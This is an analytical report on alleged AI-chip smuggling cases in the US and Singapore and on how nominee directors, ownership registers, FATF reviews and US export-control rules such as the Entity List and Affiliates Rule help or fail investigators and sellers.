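The release does not give Company-1's name, age or declared business, so outsiders can't repeat a register search on it. But Supermicro's compliance staff went much further than a register search. In August 2025 they recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. In December, cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

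If these allegations are true, a supplier could have identified Company-1's real owner, visited its warehouse and counted the boxes, and still been wrong about where the chips were. Switching on a random sample would have been a better test.

Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, which could help identify the Chinese customers. The plea proves nothing against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says the company is not a defendant. In a Taiwanese case, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in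 August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

The case of Benlin Yuan, another Operation Gatekeeper defendant, shows how a correct ownership finding could mislead. Yuan ran an IT services company in Virginia that belongs to a large IT company in Beijing. The U.S. Department of Justice does not describe this parent company as the buyer. Prosecutors allege that Yuan recruited people to inspect mislabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. Finding the parent would have led an investigator away from the logistics company, even though it might have looked like a breakthrough.

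### Borrowed names

Sometimes the company named on an order has little to do with the actual buyer. Fanyue Gong, the third person charged in Operation Gatekeeper, owns a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates obtained Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, who place orders in their own names for someone else. A register search on a straw purchaser would not identify the actual buyer.

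In American warehouses, people working for Gong allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with ones that read "SANDKYAN", the name of a company that does not exist. Looking up the name would have been an easy and effective check. The original supplier never saw the name, but a customs officer or a shipping company might have.

The case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English is unusual because a check before the sale seems to have worked. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English claimed to represent a company in Thailand and in October 2023 ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million. English signed a certificate that the servers were not destined for China and in January 2024 paid more than $20 million towards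 the order.

That month, English asked the hardware company to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about the compliance review. The company replied that Zheng's business was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company among the recipients. In February, the chip manufacturer tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through.

A register search might have confirmed that the Thai company existed and perhaps that English was not one of its directors. But a salesman need not be a director, so absence from the board alone would have been a weak reason to refuse. The list of email recipients was stronger evidence because it showed who was taking part in the deal.

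After the group lost one sale, English allegedly tried in April 2024 to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that deal also failed. By the time of the arrests almost two years later, investigators had text messages in which Kelly proposed to look for "a pass through partner for customers in China" and Zheng told Kelly not to mention China at all. A seller that rejects a suspicious company may not know who is behind it, and those people can try again under another company's name.

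### The Singapore server-fraud case

*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that Singapore prosecutors have charged three companies in the Aperia Group, along with its chief executive Alan Wei Zhaolun, finance chief Jenny Lim and head of sales Aaron Woon Guo Jie. Between November 2023 and February 2025, the three executives allegedly conspired to tell Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Preliminary investigations showed that servers went through Singapore companies to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Because the charges are about false statements, convictions would not establish that any server reached China.

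A search on Aperia would have shown a plausible buyer. It had a finance chief and a sales team, and a company called Aperia Cloud Services was an Nvidia partner. The company facing charges is Aperia Cloud Services (II), which may be a separate registration. Wei would have been easy to find, with registered interests in at least 15 firms. An investigator could have looked for those firms in shipping records, though the number is not very suspicious for the head of a group.

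Wei faces 11 charges and is accused of using more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds to buy a house, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026). Police have prohibited the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million.

Luxuriate Your Life, the fourth company charged in July 2026, does not sound like a buyer of servers. Chua describes Li Ming, a Chinese national, as its controller. Prosecutors allege that in November 2023 Li falsely told Supermicro that he was an employee and that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others. Li is also charged with fraudulent trading.

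The first alleged lie would have been hard to detect from a company register. The absence of Li's name from the business profile would have been consistent with Li being an ordinary employee, and Supermicro could not have seen any entry that named Li as controller. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry has similarly described Huang Le as one of the "key controllers" of Megaspeed at the time it investigated her.

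In November 2026, prosecutors added two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, which had allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Shi Bingzhe was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Shi faces 41 charges of consenting to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026).

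A register search could easily have missed the connection between the two firms, because a chief operating officer does not normally appear in a business profile. Dell, Supermicro and Asus had no reason to look up either firm, because Aperia had allegedly presented itself as the end user. The investigation began with an anonymous tip.

By July 2026, the Singapore case had four individual defendants, none of whom had entered a plea, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026).

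### The four answers for each buyer

The table applies the same questions to each buyer or intermediary. The answers about controllers are inferences from what prosecutors say about ownership and from what each register normally contains. "Unknown" mostly means that prosecutors have not named the company.

| Buyer or intermediary | Suspicion before the sale? | Controller found? | End user found? | Evidence that did more |
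|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Yes, from its name | Probably | No | Payments from China, allegedly fake contracts |
| ALX Solutions | Weak, from its formation date | Probably | No | Payments, freight forwarders as recipients, phone messages |
| Hao Global | Possibly, from the size of its orders | Probably | No | Payments, false shipping papers, guilty pleas |
| Gong's straw purchasers | Unknown | Probably not | No | False labels and export papers |
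| Yuan's Virginia company | Possibly, from its Chinese parent | Possibly | No | Alleged conversations about inspections and false stories |
| Thai companies in the Zheng case | Unknown | Probably not | No | Email recipients, failed end-user check, text messages |
| Company-1 in the Supermicro case | Unknown | Unknown | No | Encrypted messages, camera footage, replica servers |
| Earthmade Computer | Probably not | Probably | No | Payments, allegedly false papers |
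| Aperia Group | Probably not | Yes | No | Anonymous tip, statements to suppliers |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Possibly, from its name | Probably not | No | Statements to Supermicro |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Suppliers had no reason to look | Partly, through Shi's directorship | No | Records of 41 transactions |

A search would probably have found a controller in about half of these cases, which is better than the Tidewell example suggests. In most of that half, finding the controller would not have helped much, because the person appeared to be an ordinary business owner with no public connection to the Chinese customer.

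None of the searches would have found the end user, and the Justice Department releases on the Janford, ALX, Gatekeeper, Supermicro and Zheng cases don't name one either. Prosecutors may know the names and be withholding them. They also don't need a name to prove that someone shipped controlled chips to China without a licence, so a company can be proved to be a front even if the public doesn't know which laboratory or business used the chips.

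Payments were the most common evidence in the American cases. A seller can see some of them, such as a deposit from a company other than the customer, but only a bank or an investigator with legal powers could have seen the transfers that funded Hao Global.

### Why the totals disagree

Press reports give different totals for these prosecutions because the figures measure different things.

| Case | Amount | What the figure measures | People charged | Latest known status |
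|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford | $3.89 million | Payments from China | 4 | Indictment, November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | Alleged exports | 2 | Complaint, August 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | $160 million | Exports and attempts | 3 | Hsu and Hao Global guilty; charges against Yuan and Gong |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion, of which $510 million allegedly diverted in three weeks | Servers bought by Company-1 | 3 | Sun guilty; Liaw not guilty plea; Chang at large |
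| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million | First order, never completed | 3 | Complaints, March 2026 |
| Earthmade | $300 million | Whole alleged scheme | 1 | Charges, October 2026 |
| Singapore | 917 servers | Alleged sales by Aperia International | 5 | Charges, latest in November 2026 |

Dennis counts eleven people and about $974 million in "diverted chips and servers". That total includes Janford's payments, the Gatekeeper exports, the full Earthmade scheme and three weeks of the Supermicro scheme. Using Company-1's total purchases instead would give nearly $3 billion, but prosecutors have not said that all of those servers went to China. The $160 million for Hao Global includes attempted exports, although CyberScoop, describing the plea agreement, reports it as the value of chips sold to Chinese businesses.

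EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five cases, while the Commerce and Justice departments count 17 in six investigations. The six American cases in the table have 16 individual defendants. Adding the company Hao Global makes 17, so the departments may be counting the same cases.

### Schemes that never reach court

Court cases include only the schemes that officials caught. Suppose there are 100 fronts, half of them new companies with odd names and half established businesses. If officials catch ten of the new companies and two of the established businesses, new companies will make up 83% of the fronts in court, although they are only half of all fronts. Someone who used the court cases to decide what to search for would concentrate on the kind officials already catch most often.

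The court cases also contain no comparison group of honest buyers, so an investigator can't use them to calculate likelihood ratios. The sample is tiny, and several of its companies have not been named publicly.

Geography probably also skews the sample, because American authorities can most easily arrest people who live in the United States or travel there. Of the 16 individual defendants in the American cases, only Chang is known to be at large. This bias may explain why so many of the fronts are American companies with owners in Florida, Texas or California. A scheme that starts with a dealer in Malaysia and is run entirely from Hong Kong would be much less likely to appear in the sample. Some of those schemes may be discovered later. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step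 up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

The high share of controllers whom a search could have found deserves the same suspicion. Ho, Hsu and Lui allegedly ran companies that they owned, which made them easier to charge once investigators had evidence of the payments. An organiser who used a nominee director, an offshore shareholder and someone else's bank account would have been harder to identify and prosecute. These cases therefore show only that hidden owners are rare among the chip smugglers whom prosecutors have charged, not among chip smugglers in general.

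## Nominees and hidden owners: experiments and official reviews

Prosecutors have mostly charged people who ran companies in their own names, so other evidence is needed to judge how easily someone can control a company without appearing in its records. Researchers have posed as customers of company-formation firms, and official reviewers have examined Singapore's ownership register using non-public data. None of them were studying AI chips, but chip buyers use the same service providers and file the same forms as everyone else.

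### How stand-ins separate the record from the controller

Ms Koh, the nominee director of the invented firm Tidewell, has all the legal powers and duties of a director, but she leaves the decisions to the client. The register shows that she is legally responsible for Tidewell, but it doesn't show who runs the firm.

Singapore law creates much of the demand for people like Koh, because it requires every company to have at least one director who lives there. A German toolmaker that opens a Singapore subsidiary without sending anyone to live there will usually pay a local resident to be a director. Foreigners without Singpass, the state's digital identity, must also use a service provider to form a company. Hong Kong doesn't require a resident director, although a company's secretary must be based there.

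The Singapore High Court's judgment in *Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia* (2025) describes this business. Zheng, a chartered accountant, opened a branch in Shenzhen to attract Chinese clients, who paid about S$1,000 to S$1,400 a year. He formed or became a director of 384 companies. When he could no longer keep up, he recruited an unemployed man, Er Beng Hwa, who became a director of 186 companies and at first earned S$50 a year for each. Scammers moved more than US$2 million through two of the companies. Neither director had met the clients behind those two or looked at the bank statements.

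The entries that named Zheng and Er as directors were accurate. An investigator could have found and questioned Er without learning what the companies did, so the provider's client files would have been a better source.

A nominee shareholder such as Mr Lau, who holds Tidewell's shares for Mr Ren, separates ownership in a similar way. Hong Kong company law keeps such trusts off the register of shareholders, so a Hong Kong company with this arrangement would list only the nominee, even if everyone involved was honest. Nominee shareholding has many lawful uses. For example, brokers hold shares for thousands of clients, and employers hold them for staff who have not yet earned them.

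An offshore holding company can hide who controls a firm without using a nominee. Corran Holdings, the British Virgin Islands company behind the invented firm Larkmoor, is the real owner of Larkmoor's shares, but Corran's own owners could change without altering Larkmoor's list of shareholders. Investors from several countries often choose such a company because they want a neutral legal system or a simpler later sale.

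Some stand-ins are not professionals. *Jail for man who had firm opened in his name* (Alkhatib, 2026) describes how N. M. Pranesh, a regular in the Singapore Armed Forces, became sole director and shareholder of a company after agreeing to help a woman. The company received US$274,945 from scams, and a court sentenced Pranesh to 11 months in jail. His company might have looked more ordinary than Tidewell in a register search, because its director was a local man rather than a service provider's employee with 160 posts.

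### The Global Shell Games experiment

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how often service providers would offer a company to a stranger without asking for proof of identity. In about 2010 and 2011, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, posing as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. They asked the price of a company and which identity documents the provider needed.

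The researchers randomly assigned each provider a version of the email. Some versions came from a low-risk customer, and others contained signs of corruption or terrorism. Still others mentioned the international rules on checking customers, or offered to pay extra to avoid them. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute differences in the replies to differences in the emails.

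Of the providers' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any identity document. The second figure falls to 8.4% if unanswered emails are included, according to IFC Review's *Global Shell Games*. These two figures imply that about 38% of the emails got a reply. A provider may have ignored an email because it looked suspicious or because its staff were busy, so the 8.4% figure could make providers look more careful than they were. Even at that rate, a customer would have needed only about twelve emails on average to get an offer of an untraceable company.

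Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, a related article by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also reports relatively poor compliance in OECD countries, using data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Tax havens may have done better because larger countries had pressed them to tighten their rules. The experiment is better evidence about groups of countries than about any one country, because it covered only about eleven providers per country on average, excluding a separate sample of American providers.

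Obvious risks did not make providers much more careful. Fewer providers replied to customers who seemed corrupt, but those who did were less likely to demand certified documents than those who replied to low-risk customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) reported in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that signs of terrorism reduced both offers of anonymous companies and compliance with the rules, which can happen if more providers don't answer. Mentioning international law had no significant effect, while offering extra money reduced compliance. One provider offered to form a company anonymously for another $25.

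The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with 5,400 approaches to a pool of more than 6,000 providers. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) reported in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that compliance did not seem to have improved and might have got worse, even though many governments had tightened their rules in the meantime. This was an early analysis, and it predates Singapore's recent reforms by several years.

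Both rounds measured whether providers asked for identity documents, not whether they would have noticed a false answer. If Tidewell's provider had asked for the owner's passport and received Lau's, the provider would have counted as following the rules.

### Why a filed owner can be false

Most beneficial-owner records start with what a company reports about itself. In Singapore, the company sends a notice to anyone it believes controls it, and the company or its service provider files the details with ACRA, which runs the register. If Lau claims to be the real owner and nobody contradicts him, Tidewell's forms can be complete and consistent but still name the wrong owner.

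Relatives make this harder to detect. Suppose Ren's wife owned Tidewell's shares. She might have bought them with her own money and run the company herself, or she might be holding them for her husband. The filings could look identical in both cases. Chinese women usually keep their surnames when they marry, so an investigator might not notice the relationship.

People can also control a company without owning any shares. A contract might let an outsider choose the directors or veto large purchases. A lender that supplied most of a company's money might be able to demand repayment if the managers ignored its wishes. Hong Kong and Singapore both count significant influence or control, so someone with such power may belong in the filing. But ordinary bank loans also come with conditions, and someone has to decide when these amount to control. In the Megaspeed case, Apex's charge over equipment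 showed a financial tie that no shareholder list contained, but a charge alone does not establish control.

Ownership thresholds create a different problem, because an accurate filing can still reveal little about who owns a company. If Tidewell had five shareholders with 20% each, none would reach the 25% threshold used in Hong Kong, Singapore, mainland China and the UAE. The table shows three possible explanations for this list of shareholders.

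| Arrangement among the five | Who controls the company | Honest beneficial-owner filing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investors who make up their own minds | Nobody alone | A senior manager, in place of an owner |
| Ren supplied the money and directs all five votes | Ren | Ren |
| Three shareholders have agreed to vote together | Those three, with 60% of the votes | Normally those three |

A dishonest filing in the second case could be identical to an honest filing in the first, since both would name a manager and no owner. An official who saw only the filing and the shareholder list could not tell whether Ren existed. To find out, the official would need to know who paid for the shares or received the dividends.

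Lowering the threshold to 10% would put all five shareholders in the filing. That would give investigators more names to search, but it would not reveal Ren if the five concealed their agreement. It would also make many small investors report their stakes, even those with no influence over the company.

### The 2026 review of Singapore

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and reviews how well countries meet them. Its *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), which followed a visit that ended in July 2025, rated the country's transparency about company ownership as moderately effective, the second-lowest of four grades.

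About 91% of Singapore's companies and limited liability partnerships had filed their beneficial owners with ACRA, and officials can search the data immediately. The register's main weakness is accuracy. FATF calls the information "largely unverified" beyond the checks that service providers make on their own clients. ACRA had audited fewer than 1% of the entities on the register, and did not choose them based on the risk of their business.

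Singapore therefore depends heavily on the providers, but during the five-year review period ACRA did not inspect about 45% of them, which it considered lower risk. Its 1,572 inspections found only 20 breaches of the rules on checking customers and their owners. That could mean providers mostly do their job well, or that inspections often miss problems. Singapore's figures probably understate the number of errors, because supervisors count how many requirements a firm broke, not how many times it broke them.

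In December 2024, 4,165 companies, about 1% of the register, had listed only foreign corporations as their beneficial owners. A Singapore official who looked up one of these companies would still not know which person owned it, just like someone who found Corran in Larkmoor's public filings. The official could ask the service provider or the other country's authorities for a name, but that takes time.

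Some foreign companies with Singapore bank accounts don't appear in the register, because a company that does not carry on business in Singapore can open an account without registering with ACRA. Singapore rates these companies as high risk for money laundering. Officials rely on the bank to know who owns such a company, and they must first find out which bank it uses.

Singapore's investigators usually get ownership information from banks and other regulated businesses instead of ACRA's central register. This suggests that they don't find the register very useful, although banks may be the best place to start anyway because they also have payment records.

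Defending the government's system in July 2026, Pillai (2026), in *Oral Answer by Senior Minister of State for Law Mr Murali Pillai*, told parliament that Singapore had performed well overall and would study FATF's recommendations. He also said that companies must verify their ownership information periodically. FATF says companies must contact their controllers every year but don't have to verify anyone's identity. Both statements can be true if asking the same person again counts as verification, but asking again would not expose a nominee who repeats a false answer.

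### Older reviews of the UAE, Hong Kong and mainland China

FATF's previous round of reviews covered the other three jurisdictions before several of their current rules existed. Its 2020 review of the UAE described a fragmented system with 39 company registries. FATF put the country on its "grey list" for closer monitoring in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, a few months after the current beneficial-ownership rules took effect. The removal is some evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how many of the owners named in filings are the real owners.

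The reviewers visited Hong Kong in late 2018, months after companies began keeping their registers of significant controllers, so they could examine the new rules but had little evidence of how they worked in practice. Officials still can't search all of these registers at once for a person's name.

FATF gave mainland China its lowest grade for ownership transparency in 2019, years before the country began collecting beneficial owners' names. The grade is therefore not a reliable guide to the new records, though they may still be inaccurate.

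### Singapore's new rules for service providers

Singapore passed two laws in July 2024 to address some of these weaknesses. According to ACRA's *Corporate Service Providers Act 2024*, every business providing corporate services in or from Singapore has had to register since 9 June 2025. Previously, firms that did not file documents with ACRA for their clients did not have to register and had no duty to check for money laundering.

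A person may now act as a nominee director by way of business only if a registered provider arranges the appointment and judges that person fit and proper. ACRA introduced this rule because providers had been giving the job to unqualified people, as Zheng did with Er. Providers that break anti-money-laundering rules face penalties of up to S$100,000.

The companion law, which introduced the central lists of nominees, also requires foreign companies registered in Singapore to keep lists of their nominee directors, according to Allen & Gledhill's *Companies and Limited Liability Partnerships (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2024*. FATF's reviewers did not assess how well the central lists work because the lists were only weeks old when the reviewers left.

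The courts have become stricter too. In Zheng's case, a lower court had imposed fines totalling S$8,500, but the High Court replaced them with ten months in jail. Jail is now the expected sentence for people who make a business of taking directorships without supervising the companies. The court reasoned that such people intend from the start to neglect their duties, so their failure is not mere carelessness.

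*Former Directors Of Corporate Service Provider Jailed For Companies Act Offences* (Singapore Police Force, 2025) reports the first conviction of a service provider under this approach, in December 2025. Two people had formed 109 companies for foreign clients in four months of 2020 and installed two local residents as directors. The organisers each received ten months in jail. *Director And Employee Of Corporate Service Provider Sentenced For Companies Act Offences* (Singapore Police Force, 2026) reports that courts jailed a director and an employee of another provider in September 2026. That provider's clients were mainly from mainland China.

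Of the 109 companies in the earlier case, 16 (about 15%) together received more than US$14.6 million from fraud victims. Some of the others may have been involved in crimes that the police did not find, but an investigator still couldn't assume that a company was a front just because it used this provider. The convictions make the provider's client list a better place to look than a random list of companies.

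ACRA's enforcement figures don't yet show a surge under the new law. By November 2026, ACRA's *Suspended & cancelled registrations* listed seven registrations cancelled under the new Act and one suspended. ACRA cancelled eight under the old rules in 2024 alone. The list gives only section numbers as reasons for the new cancellations, so it doesn't show whether they involved hidden owners.

False filings are much harder to catch than missing ones, because a computer can find an empty entry, but someone has to investigate to find out that a name is wrong. FATF reports that ACRA began prosecutions against 312 companies in 2024 for not filing their beneficial owners. From 2021 to 2024, it cancelled only six providers' registrations for knowingly filing false beneficial owners, and courts convicted five individuals, whose fines ranged from S$2,400 to S$27,000.

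FATF also describes a case that began in 2021, when ACRA received information that a person's identity had been misused to make them a director of more than 200 companies. ACRA found that a provider had filed documents naming the person as a director, shareholder or beneficial owner without their consent. It cancelled the provider's registration that year. The court case began in 2023 and was still open at the time of FATF's review.

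Punishment can come long after a company has served its purpose. In May 2026, a court fined Robert Sinpraseuth S$108,000 for authorising false filings in 2019, according to ACRA's *An Individual Fined $108,000 for Authorising False Filings* (2026). ACRA says the maximum penalty for a false declaration is a S$50,000 fine, two years in jail or both. Jail might deter a local nominee, but an organiser abroad may not expect to face a Singapore court.

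### Who should be able to see the owners

The public can't search beneficial-owner records in any of the four jurisdictions. Supporters of open registers argue that public access would help find mistakes. A former business partner or a journalist might recognise a false name that an official would accept. Outsiders could also check whether several apparently unrelated companies have the same owner.

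Open records would also help foreign investigators, because formal requests between governments can be slow. Singapore received 988 requests for legal assistance during FATF's review period, and 34% were still pending or only partly answered. Pillai says the country answers simple requests in as little as three days and complex ones in about ten weeks on average. Ten weeks could be too long if a front company sends its servers abroad within days of receiving them.

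The main argument against open registers is that they expose honest people to harm. The European Union had required its members to open their beneficial-owner registers to everyone, but its Court of Justice struck down that requirement on 22 November 2022. One of the cases came from a businessman who often travelled to unstable countries and said that publishing his ownership interests would increase his risk of kidnapping. The court held that unlimited public access seriously interfered with privacy and went further than necessary.

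The court recognised that journalists and groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the records, and a 2024 EU law gives them a route to access. This seems a reasonable compromise, since most of the benefit probably comes from a small number of skilled users. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and a registry that delays or resists requests could make the right almost useless.

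The privacy argument is weaker for owners who hold shares in their own names, since Hong Kong and Singapore already sell those names to anyone. Opening the other records would mainly expose people who own companies through nominees or offshore firms. Some of them are hiding from creditors or the police, but others may have a violent former spouse or live in a country where rich families are targets. A public register would need exceptions for people in danger, and those exceptions could be abused.

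A 2021 US law required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, and reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. It kept the requirement for foreign companies registered to do business there, but they don't have to report American owners.

The exemption covers companies like Janford, ALX Solutions and Hao Global, which prosecutors describe as parts of chip-smuggling schemes. The public lost nothing directly because the Treasury's database was never open to it, but law enforcement lost a possible source. In those three cases, officials found the alleged owners without the database. The loss would matter more if an American front used a nominee, although the real owner might have filed a false name. The government said the exemption would spare ordinary businesses paperwork, a real benefit because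 nearly all the companies that had to report were honest.

Public access alone doesn't make a register accurate. Britain opened its beneficial-owner register in 2016, but until 2024 the registry had little power to question what companies filed. Outsiders could find absurd entries and complain about them, but a plausible false name could easily stay on the register.

Opening a register to the public could make false filings more common. If Tidewell had named Ren truthfully because only officials could see the entry, publishing it would reveal him at once. But later hidden owners would have more reason to lie, because they would know that their filings would be public. Unless Singapore then checked far more than 1% of its entries, readers would often find only the nominee's name, which they can already buy for S$5.50.

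## How governments and sellers act on ownership evidence

A seller that looks up Tidewell and finds only Ms Koh and Mr Lau still has to decide whether to ship the forty servers. Officials likewise decide whether to restrict a company or prosecute the people who run it. These decisions require different amounts of evidence, so a filing that is too weak to support a conviction can still be a good reason not to sell.

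### Standards of proof

Sellers need the least evidence to act. No export rule obliges a manufacturer to sell servers to a trading firm, so it can refuse because of a suspicion it cannot prove. If a sale raises red flags, the exporter must resolve them before shipping and must not "self-blind" by ignoring relevant information, according to archived guidance on Hong Kong from the Bureau of Industry and Security. US export rules treat deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge.

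The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) describes the test for adding a company to the Entity List. Officials must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. The End-User Review Committee, whose members come from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments and sometimes the Treasury, decides by majority vote. Since a significant risk is enough, the committee could list Megaspeed without finding that it had diverted any chips.

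A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, normally including proof that the defendant broke the law wilfully. The Commerce Department can also fine a seller without a criminal case. It has to show only that a violation probably happened, and the seller can be liable even if it didn't know about the violation.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they need | What registers can contribute |
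|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a sale | Seller | Any doubt | Formation date, address, parent company, nominee marks |
| Entity List | Committee of officials | Reasonable cause, from specific facts | Former names, subsidiaries, shared directors |
| Civil fine | Commerce Department | A probable violation | Ownership that the seller could have found |
| Conviction | Judge or jury | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Who signed a filing, and when |

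These rules give sellers a reason to turn away honest customers. The maximum civil fine for a large sale is twice its value, so a distributor that would earn $1 million on a $10 million order could be fined $20 million. If officials caught every front and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would exceed the profit once the chance that the buyer was a front passed 5%. In the illustrative calculation for Larkmoor, a firm with a crowded address and a filing agent's phone number had a 6% chance of being a front. The distributor would be sensible to refuse the order, although 94 of every 100 such firms would be honest. Officials don't catch every front and fines are often smaller, so real sellers can accept a risk higher than 5%.

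Registers contribute least to a conviction, but they can support other evidence. For example, if a man tells a supplier that he has nothing to do with a company, a company filing with his signature helps prove that he lied.

### Checks before a sale

In its May 2025 guidance on AI chip diversion, the bureau tells sellers to check a new customer's formation date and who owns it, in particular whether its parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also tells them to ask whether the data centre that will house the chips has enough power, cooling and space.

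Tidewell would fail the check on its date because it was formed in March 2025. It would pass the check on its parent because its only shareholder on file is an individual. Its registered address is a service provider's office, which could not power the servers. Forty servers with eight chips each would need about 480 kilowatts, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

Tidewell could answer that it has rented space in a data centre. The seller could then ask for the lease and confirm it by calling the data centre on a number that Tidewell did not supply. This is probably the most useful check, since it concerns where the chips are supposed to go. Faking half a megawatt of electricity supply would be much harder than hiring a nominee for a few hundred dollars. But a real lease shows only that the space exists, and the servers could still go elsewhere.

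The guidance does not ban sales to new companies, but a seller that ignored the guidance would have trouble arguing later that it had no reason to be suspicious.

Officials can also warn sellers privately. The law firm Wiggin and Dana (2024) describes several kinds of letter that the bureau uses to alert exporters to parties that are not on any public list, including "red flag" letters and "is informed" letters. An "is informed" letter can impose a licence requirement on the exporter that receives it. A company could therefore lose its American suppliers without any public record of the reason.

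### Listed addresses in Hong Kong

In June 2024, the US began to list addresses without naming the companies that used them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) introduced these entries with eight addresses in Hong Kong. The addresses belonged to service providers, including temporary offices, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Adding Only Addresses to Entity List Could Cause Screening Challenges, Industry Says* (2024). Shell companies had repeatedly used them to buy or ship controlled goods illegally, and some already appeared on US lists under several company names.

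The bureau lists addresses to counter people who abandon a listed company and form another under a new name, often with the same provider. It had usually avoided listing the providers themselves because their names seldom appear on export papers.

An exporter needs a licence if any company using a listed address is the buyer, end user, or intermediate or final recipient of controlled goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security added more addresses in August 2024, and the notice in the Federal Register (2024) said that officials would apply a presumption of refusal to licence applications involving any company at those addresses. The bureau's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) added four more addresses that November.

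Listing an address can harm unrelated tenants. Suppose the bureau listed the office of Larkmoor's service provider. A firm that repaired hospital scanners and used the same provider would then need a licence for controlled American parts, and would probably not get one, even though nobody suspected it of anything. Either the repair firm or Larkmoor could avoid the requirement by moving to another office.

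The address listings are partly a way to put pressure on service providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns them that if their address goes on the list, they and all the customers who use it will need licences. A provider with hundreds of clients could lose many of them because of one front company, so it has a reason to ask more questions before accepting a new client. It is unclear whether providers have become more careful.

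The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, treats it as a red flag when a customer shares only an address with a listed company. The exporter has to check that the two are different companies and that the customer won't pass the goods to the listed one. If it is satisfied on both points, it can ship without an extra licence.

The same document explains how exporters should compare addresses. "Suite 3, 4/F" matches "Room 03, 4th Floor" in the same building, and an address can match even if the building's name is missing. If exporters can't confidently tell two addresses apart, they should treat them as the same. A badly written address could therefore cause delays for companies in neighbouring rooms, though an exporter can ask the customer or the bureau to clarify it.

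Screening by address also caused practical problems. Mark Renfeld, an export compliance manager at Hewlett Packard, told officials in June 2024 that some compliance staff relied on names to find matches. His company would have to check every order by hand until it had new software. Another company representative said their business did not always collect an address when it made a sale.

The first address listings accompanied controls on trade with Russia. The listings add little to the restrictions on the most powerful AI chips, which already need a licence for export to Hong Kong, but they matter more for ordinary chips and components.

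### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, the Entity List generally covered only the companies named on it and their branches. A listed company could form a legally separate subsidiary, which could buy American goods until officials found and listed it. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. It also covered companies owned by listed military users and by certain people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

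Exporters have to add together the stakes of all the listed owners. Suppose Quillbrook Systems, an invented Malaysian company, has three shareholders:

| Shareholder | On the Entity List? | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| First technology group | Yes | 30% |
| Second technology group | Yes | 25% |
| Founder | No | 45% |

Neither group owns half of Quillbrook, but their stakes of 30% and 25% add up to 55%, so the rule covers it. If the two groups faced different restrictions, the stricter ones would apply. A screening program that tested each shareholder separately against the 50% threshold would wrongly clear the company.

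If Quillbrook owns 50% of a subsidiary, the rule covers that subsidiary too, because a company that falls under the rule counts in full as a restricted owner of the next one. This is true even though multiplying the stakes, as for Ashlake's dividends, would give the listed groups only 27.5% (55% × 50%). The bureau's example works the same way, with listed owners holding 35% and 15%.

The threshold is easy to get around. If the second group sold 6% of the company to the founder, the listed owners would have 49% and Quillbrook would no longer meet the threshold. A large minority stake would still be a red flag, as would shared board members. If Quillbrook bought goods on behalf of a listed owner, it would probably be breaking the law whoever its shareholders were.

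A nominee can defeat the rule more completely. If the second group's 25% were in the name of a director's cousin, the exporter would find only one listed owner, with 30%. The rule makes exporters strictly liable, so an exporter that shipped to Quillbrook could be fined over a shareholder it could not realistically have discovered.

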